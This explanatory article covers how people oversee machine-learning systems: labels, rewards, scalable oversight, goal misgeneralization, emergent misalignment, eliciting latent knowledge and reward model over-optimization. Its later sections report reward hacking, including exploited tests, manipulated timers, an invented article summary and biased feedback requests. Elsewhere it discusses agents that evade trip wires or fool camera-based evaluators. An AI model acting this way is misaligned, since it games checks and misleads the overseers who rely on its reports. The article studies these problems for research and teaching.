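# Human oversight of machine-learning systems as they take on more tasks and become harder to inspect

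## What does it mean to supervise a system that learns?

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples or scores instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for each case. Most current systems, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Human oversight, or supervision, of such a system covers everything people do, during training and use, to find out whether it behaves as they intended and to correct it.

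Most of that effort consists of labeling examples for the system to learn from and setting a goal for it to pursue. Both methods work best when the system does one narrow job that its supervisors could do themselves. Neither condition holds for a system that does many kinds of tasks, outperforms its supervisors at some of them, and produces more than anyone can read.

### Training from labels and from rewards

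Supervised learning starts from labelled data, which are examples paired with the answer or rating a person gave them, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a bug report with the repair an engineer wrote. The network produces an output for each input, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the average loss, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a great many times. Language models begin with a version that needs no human labeller, because the input is a stretch of text and the label is the word that comes next.

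Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of right answers. The system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A chess program might receive only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It has to work out how to win, so it can find moves its developers never considered, but also ways of scoring that they never considered and do not want. When developers can't write the reward as a rule, they often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer.

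Engineers write a neural network's structure, the loss or reward, and the loop that adjusts the network's parameters. They do not write its behaviour, which training leaves spread across those parameters. An engineer who dislikes something an ordinary program does can look for the responsible line and change it, but correcting a trained network usually means training it again with different examples or scores, then checking what else changed.

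### One software patch and the people around it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice when they double-click the "pay" button. A developer describes the fault in a sentence. The agent finds the payment code, changes it, runs the project's tests and submits a patch.

People shaped that patch before the developer typed anything. Staff at the company that built the model chose the code and text it learned from, and if much of that code handles repeated clicks badly, the model may learn to do the same. Engineers wrote sample repairs for it to imitate, or compared pairs of its attempts and marked the better one. Someone also set the reward, which for coding is often whether a patch passes a set of automatic tests. Whoever picks those tests decides what counts as fixed.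 If none of them simulates a double click, a patch that ignores double clicks gets the same reward as one that handles them. Finally, the company tested the finished model on new tasks, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and decided whether to release it to customers.

The remaining chances for people to intervene come while the system is in use. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, the agent's draft becomes a pull request, the standard way to propose a change to a project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes how automated systems build and test the changed code, and a human reviewer accepts, adjusts or rejects it. After that, the shop's staff can watch the live system for double charges and remove the patch if any appear.

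These interventions differ in how much of the agent's behavior they affect. Labels and rewards change the parameters, and so affect everything the agent does afterwards. Rejecting a pull request stops only that patch, and the agent may well make the same mistake in another project unless somebody uses the rejection to train it.

### How much there is to supervise

By September 2026, more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas. There were 110 million of these drafts in one month, which GitHub treats as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. Reading each one for ten minutes would take about 115,000 people working full time. Ten minutes is also a short review, since 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. The share of machine-written code can be higher inside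 large companies. Google's chief executive put it at 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that engineers must approve the code.

The tasks have grown longer as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus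 4.6. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models had reached about a human working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months.

The growth rate deserves more trust than the level. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work also looks harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the projected task lengths 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. When the research group Epoch AI tried six leading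 models on its own office tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These caveats do little to make a supervisor's job easier. A model with a 50% horizon of one week fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and somebody has to identify the failures from a week's worth of output.

### Cost, skill and hidden reasons

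Supervision can fall short because good judgement takes too much time to give often. A senior engineer could spend an afternoon establishing whether the double-click patch is sound. Nobody will spend that long on every patch, let alone on each of the many thousands of attempts an agent makes in training, so most of them get a glance or an automatic test. Review time is already a problem in ordinary companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million recorded work events and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but part of the gain did not result in more software. With agents, the cause was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. The reviewers were evidently still finding things to object to, but the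 data cannot show what they missed.

A judge may also lack the skill to evaluate the work. Suppose the agent's patch changes how the shop encrypts card numbers, and the reviewer knows web design but no cryptography. More time will not help much. The shop can hire a cryptographer, but that will not work when no available expert can assess the patch. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks on which they need this kind of help, so they also struggle to verify that a method for helping them works. It also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained by such a method appears to misbehave, since the system may be at fault or the overseer may have misunderstood a good decision.

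The third difficulty is that the reasons for a system's behaviour may be hidden even when the behaviour is plainly fine. Two agents might submit identical, correct patches, though one has learned to repair faults and the other has learned to produce whatever passes when its work seems likely to be checked, and to cut corners otherwise. Even an expert could not tell the agents apart by reviewing the patch, because the difference lies in what each would do on another occasion.

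In practice, the three shortfalls are hard to tell apart. A competent reviewer with five minutes for a two-hour job will make the same mistakes as an incompetent one. It is still useful to ask which shortfall a remedy addresses, because money buys more attention and sometimes more expertise, but neither reveals a reason that leaves no trace in the work.

### The problem as Wiener, Amodei and Bowman stated it

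All three difficulties appear, in rough form, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that people can always correct the machines they build. His main argument was that people may react too slowly, so that their criticism of a machine arrives long after it could have done any good, much as a driver may react to a wall only after hitting it. He also described a factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

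Wiener's best evidence came from a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and it occasionally stopped to recalculate which weights fitted the games it had won, so it learned in the sense described above. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such techniques take away the designer's "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He warned that people who cannot interfere once a machine is running had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Checkers was an easy case, though, because the programmer could still see who had won.

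Fifty-six years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned part of this worry into a research problem. It uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot's owners care about roughly how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Such a signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a robot can do well on the proxy without doing what people want. For example, it could remove the visible dirt by sweeping it under the rug.

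Amodei and colleagues called the problem "scalable oversight" and treated it as a question of how to use a limited amount of evaluation. They proposed training in which the system receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while its makers still judge it on all of them. An office-cleaning robot, for example, would have to learn which easily checked signals predict the verdict of a careful evaluation, and under what conditions. In one variant, the robot could request evaluations of the attempts it would learn most from. As a first experiment, they suggested simple tasks such as balancing a pole, with the reward given on a random 10% of attempts. The scheme assumes that people can reach a trustworthy verdict if they put in enough time and effort, which seems reasonable for judging whether an office is clean.

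Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human level. In one of their examples, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or false. They ask whether people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or the literature. As a first attempt to study such situations while people who know the answers can still mark the results, they gave non-experts an unreliable chat assistant to help with hard exam and reading questions. Their definition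 also includes models that deliberately mislead their supervisors, so it covers systems that hide their reasons.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. In 2016 it referred mainly to supervising systems with limited expert time. Since 2022 it has usually meant methods that keep supervision reliable enough for training when people alone cannot judge the work. A technique that makes scarce expert hours go further addresses the 2016 problem, but it doesn't help with a task on which no expert can tell good work from bad.

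### Good enough to detect, good enough to train on

Much oversight is useful without being reliable enough to train on. Suppose a company's agent has written 10,000 patches, and 1% of them contain a security hole. A reviewer who can recognise the hole has a 63% chance of finding at least one by reading 100 patches picked at random, and a 95% chance by reading 300. The company can therefore discover the problem and withdraw the agent after examining 3% of its output.

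Amodei and colleagues describe a detector they call a trip wire. Developers deliberately leave a weakness in the agent's environment that a well-behaved agent has no reason to exploit, and they stop the agent immediately if it does. The researchers acknowledge that this does not fix the underlying fault, though it may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. A sufficiently capable agent might also recognise the trip wire, avoid it and cause harm in less obvious ways.

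Training a system requires more feedback than detecting problems does. It depends on judgments about which of two acceptable-looking patches is better, not just whether something is wrong, and it needs enough of these judgments to steer the parameters. If a reviewer reads only 3% of the patches, the other 97% go unscored unless a proxy scores them in the reviewer's place.

A judge's errors also have different effects when it trains a system than when it only monitors one. A judge that catches 95% of insecure patches is excellent as an alarm, because an agent that keeps producing them will soon set it off. But if the same judge determines the rewards over a million training attempts, the insecure patches it misses earn full marks, and reinforcement learning makes whatever earns full marks more frequent. If the misses share a feature that the agent can reproduce, such as a hole spread across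 several files, training will favour patches with that feature, and the judge will catch less than 95% of the insecure patches it receives.

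## How much of a system's behaviour do labelled examples settle?

A label settles what a system should do in one case. The system's supervisors care about millions of other cases, and they rely on it to treat those the same way. This is reasonable when the new cases resemble the labelled ones and the labeller could see what had happened, but it becomes less so as systems take on more kinds of work.

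### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the online shop's developers check 3,000 of their coding agent's actions, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the agent errs with probability p on each action, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 checks. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

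After 3,000 checks that find no errors, the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. An agent with an error rate just under that limit would still make almost 10,000 mistakes in ten million actions. To be equally confident that it would make fewer than ten, the developers would need three million checks that find no errors. At ten minutes each, those checks would occupy about 250 people for a year.

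The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them can at best conclude that the rate is below 6/n, and one who cannot recognise a certain kind of error cannot learn how often it occurs, however many checks they make.

The bound also no longer holds under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in the test. Say the shop expands to Japan, and 1% of the agent's actions now involve a payment system that never came up in the checks. Even if the test was sound, the agent could get all of those actions wrong, making 100,000 mistakes in ten million actions.

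### Many rules fit the same labels

A system that sorts inputs described by 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If people correctly label 3,000 of them, any set of answers for the other 1,045,576 is consistent with those labels. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits many rules that differ on new cases. Training still produces one rule, which depends on the network's structure and the training procedure. These favour some patterns, often simpler ones, over others. A network could not generalise without such biases, but the rule they favour may differ from the one its developers intended.

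In the classic demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The reward served as a label here, and it was exactly right. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right scored the same. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation while the intended goal does not.

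The agent might have been heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in training. To test this, the researchers built levels with a wall it could pass through, and it kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had thus learned different substitutes for the coin. In another game, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

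An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A few well-chosen cases helped far more than all those levels. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a replication at DeepMind in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. In both cases the researchers already knew which feature to vary. The agents were also small networks that learned one game from scratch, so the experiments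 show that a correct reward can fail to determine which goal a system learns, but give little idea of how often this happens in a modern language model.

### When narrow examples change unrelated behaviour

The CoinRun agent failed in the game it was trained on. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that a narrow set of examples can also change a language model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes that dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

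Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and used another model to score the answers. Some answers suggested violence as a source of cash or argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Its rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because those questions were not chosen for their results.

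Any further training can damage a model, so the comparisons matter. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, where writing it implied no ill will towards the user. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI obtained similar results with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. They think such examples strengthen patterns for malicious characters that the network had already learned from its original training text.

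Follow-up work in 2026 has narrowed the finding considerably. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models only two showed it in both training runs, and both of those have more than 200 billion parameters. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and did so too early for this to work, although medical advice also has more in common with test questions about harm.

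In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, which fits the idea that the effect needs a larger model. But on a broader set of 3,202 test items, the same training increased discriminatory answers by 18% of the maximum possible increase. The two newest models changed least overall, though for one of them the fine-tuning method may have adjusted too little of the network.

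Researchers still disagree about the cause. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences and got misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, about as often as other researchers had found with insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes the near-instant recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples largely to a difference in response length. But Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed, so fine-tuning alone does not account for the whole effect.

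The most troubling follow-up for a supervisor found that a model that seems repaired can still be misaligned on some prompts. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. The model could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from coding. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data from the start, with 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Even the educational code, which was harmless in the original experiment, caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts mentioned an educational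 purpose. A developer could ask the standard questions thousands of times and calculate a reassuringly low bound on the rate of misaligned answers, but it would hold only for prompts without the cue.

### Getting more from fewer labels

Since nobody can label every kind of case, one response is to learn more from each label. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a scheme for this that rewards only a fraction of attempts, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

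A second model learns from the scored attempts to predict the reward, then estimates it for the rest, and training can give less weight to uncertain estimates. Today's reward models generalise from a limited number of human comparisons in much the same way. Unscored attempts are also useful, because the system can learn from them what its actions lead to. Amodei and colleagues suggested trying this on Atari games, where an agent given a handful of rewards might discover that the number on the screen tracks them. They also proposed a harder version in which the agent can alter the displayed number without changing its real score. In that version, the labels fit both "raise the score" and "raise the number on the screen" unless one of the few scored attempts involves tampering.

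In active learning, the system chooses which examples to have labelled, so it can ask about cases it is unsure of and can need far fewer labels. Suppose a customer-service agent has to learn the largest refund, between $1 and $1,000, that it may approve alone. If it asks about $500, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, ten answers will settle the limit to the dollar. With amounts picked at random, it would need about 1,500 labels on average to see both the limit and the amount one dollar above it. But ten answers are enough only if the agent is right to assume that there is a single limit. Questions about amounts would not reveal, for example, that the shop never refunds gift cards.

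A system can also be confidently wrong. A common way to find doubtful cases is to train several copies and ask people about inputs on which the copies disagree. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misdirected behaviour in agents trained from different random starting points, so those agents would probably have agreed to run right, and people would not have been consulted. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* offers a partial solution. Its improved agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there, and it turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck. Developers using this method need examples of the new situation in advance, but they don't have to label them.

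All of these techniques reduce the cost of judgement, but they still depend on people's few verdicts being right.

### When the labeller is fooled

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when the verdicts are wrong because the evidence misleads the person giving them. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. One network, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from its current view and a proposed series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Many of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or leave the camera showing the diamond in place after a thief has taken it.

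To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering internally. The "latent knowledge" of the title is information like this, which the network uses but which does not appear in its output. The obvious way to extract it is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the training answers for simple scenarios where they are sure what happened.

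Two different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into an answer. A "human simulator" estimates what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
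| A thief takes it and the camera hides the theft | Present | Gone | Present |

In the top two rows, the reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. Adding cases like the bottom row penalises the direct translator for correct answers, because a real diamond and a hidden theft then get the same label. Networks are sometimes more accurate than the faulty labels they learn from, but these faults follow a pattern that a network can learn. Leaving out the doubtful cases removes the bad labels, but it also removes every case that could distinguish the two reporters.

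Christiano and colleagues work through a series of remedies and look for a counterexample to each. In one remedy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, and a reporter that imitates the observer gets the case wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label the operator can give, because the operator can only use tricks that humans understand. It would still fail if the vault's AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

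In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One prizewinning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "present", while the direct translator's stays the same. It is hard to tell from inside the predictor whether a change in the world is small. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly alters the meaning.

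These counterexamples need only be conceivable, because the researchers want a method that works however capable AI becomes. They therefore rule out a guarantee, but they don't show which reporter an actual network would learn. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a version of that question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, using only easy questions from Alice's prompts. On hard questions from Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, though only 40% on a set of science questions. Labels on easy questions were thus often enough to recover the correct answer when the model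 gave a false one. However, the set-up was favourable, because they had also trained each model on the correct answers, and the questions involved only concepts that people already have.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, change the labels instead, by attaching to each training example a description of how reliable its evaluator was. When the model is used, they give it a description of a more reliable evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's sums were right and earned some reward for agreeing with wrong ones. The description gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which was at least 50% in training and 0% in testing. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions, but the method failed in three of nine runs.

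The researchers could describe the evaluator's weakness accurately because they had invented it. In the vault case, nobody would know which videos had fooled the labeller. Developers could still vary something they understand, such as the number of cameras, and ask the model to answer as if there were no blind spots. The labels would not show whether the model had learned to report where the diamond really was or what a person with very many cameras would believe.

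## What goes wrong when a system is trained towards a stated goal?

A label covers a case that somebody has looked at, but a reward function also scores behaviour that its designers never imagined. If some unwanted behaviour scores well, a system that tries enough different things will find it, and the reward will reinforce it.

### Goals written as formulas

Suppose the online shop puts an agent in charge of its checkout and deducts a point for every double charge. The agent can get a perfect score by refusing all payments. The developers therefore add a point for each completed payment and raise the penalty for a double charge to ten points. The agent then gains by switching off the fraud check, since a payment with a stolen card also counts as completed. The developers can penalise fraud too, but they tend to notice that a term is missing only after the agent has exploited its absence.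 A formula gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, so the agent will give up any amount of it for a slight gain in something the formula counts.

Some goals are much easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, with smaller bonuses for height, the work done by the joints and backward movement. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one whose reward came from a person comparing video clips.

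### Rewards learned from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how the second robot learned. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model gives each clip a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

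P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the two clips' scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose clip A. The prediction rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose, so the loss is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%.

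This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the result. Comparisons therefore teach the reward model which of two patches is better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

Three processes run side by side. The robot practises, and reinforcement learning raises its predicted reward. The software picks pairs of clips of this practice and sends them to a person to compare, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The reward model keeps training on all the comparisons so far. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. On standard robotics tasks with a known reward, training on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as training on that reward directly.

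The method got much more out of each human judgement, but it failed in two ways. In the video game Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps, because people can then judge strange behaviour as it appears. In another experiment, OpenAI reports, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. More comparisons of the original clips would not have helped, because the evaluators were mistaken about what they saw.

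### From backflips to chatbots

Developers of language models use much the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start by fine-tuning a model on answers that people wrote. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, people compare the answers, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is often another language model, altered to output a single number. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

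In that last step, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes

r(answer) − λ log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current model's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model. For example, suppose the trained model gives only answers from a set that the starting model produced 1% of the time, in the same proportions as before. Each of those answers is now 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

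### How hard can developers push a reward model?

A reward model is a proxy, so an answer can score highly without being good. Finding out when the score stops matching the quality of the answers requires measuring the true reward at many points during training, which takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

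They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model as it is: the model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence in that case is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

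Here α sets how much the true reward gains from optimisation at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The starting model's average answer has a reward of zero. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the slope of R, α − 2βd, is zero at d = 2, where the true reward peaks. The true reward returns to zero at d = α/β = 4.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
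| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

With these invented constants, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of ten, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. A developer watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop. The shape of the curve deserves some trust because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

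The reinforcement learning formula also rises and then falls, but it contains log d instead of d, so the fall comes much later for the same constants. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because the constants differ between the methods and reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted true reward against the proxy's score instead of d, the methods looked much more alike. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

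Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better among those the labellers compared, and the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher at any length. Training would then make the language model's answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. This is another case of distribution shift, caused here by the training itself. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score one point higher on the proxy are then half a point better on average, so optimising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

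Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the damage from over-optimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward model barely beat chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimization worse, but the researchers compared only those two sizes. The KL penalty improved the true reward no more than stopping training early would have. The researchers suspect this result may depend on their settings.

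Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra β × d × log k in true reward under reinforcement learning. With the same constants as before, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 4 from 2.6 to 4.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

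*Scaling Laws* measures only the gap between a reward model and the gold model that supplied its labels. The gold model's scores were treated as correct by definition, so the experiments could not reveal a failure like that of the robot hand that fooled its evaluators. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advise caution in applying the formulas to models that can.

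*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that over-optimization also happens in newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. When GPT-4's verdicts stood in for the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The comparisons evidently still serve as a proxy, because the language model can exploit patterns in them directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines a question left open by the 2022 experiments: how far a given amount of preference data allows a model to move before the gains run out. Its analysis treats the distance and the amount of data as separate budgets, but it is a theoretical step towards accurate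 scaling laws and does not yet show developers when to stop training.

### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward function without doing what its designers intended it to measure. The term includes over-optimizing against a reward model, but most of the recent evidence comes from agents whose work is scored by a program.

In 2025, METR reported that frontier models working on tasks that resemble AI research had exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their programs' speed, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. Such reports are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, because other people can inspect the scoring program and the exploit, but poor evidence of how common it is. As the survey argues, the rates depend on the particular tasks and on the software around the model,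 so they should not be pooled or used to infer a trend with model size.

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning gives a better idea of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to summarise articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that program and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a customer service agent can protect its ratings by giving the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. Every frontier model in the study exploited most of the settings at least some of the time.

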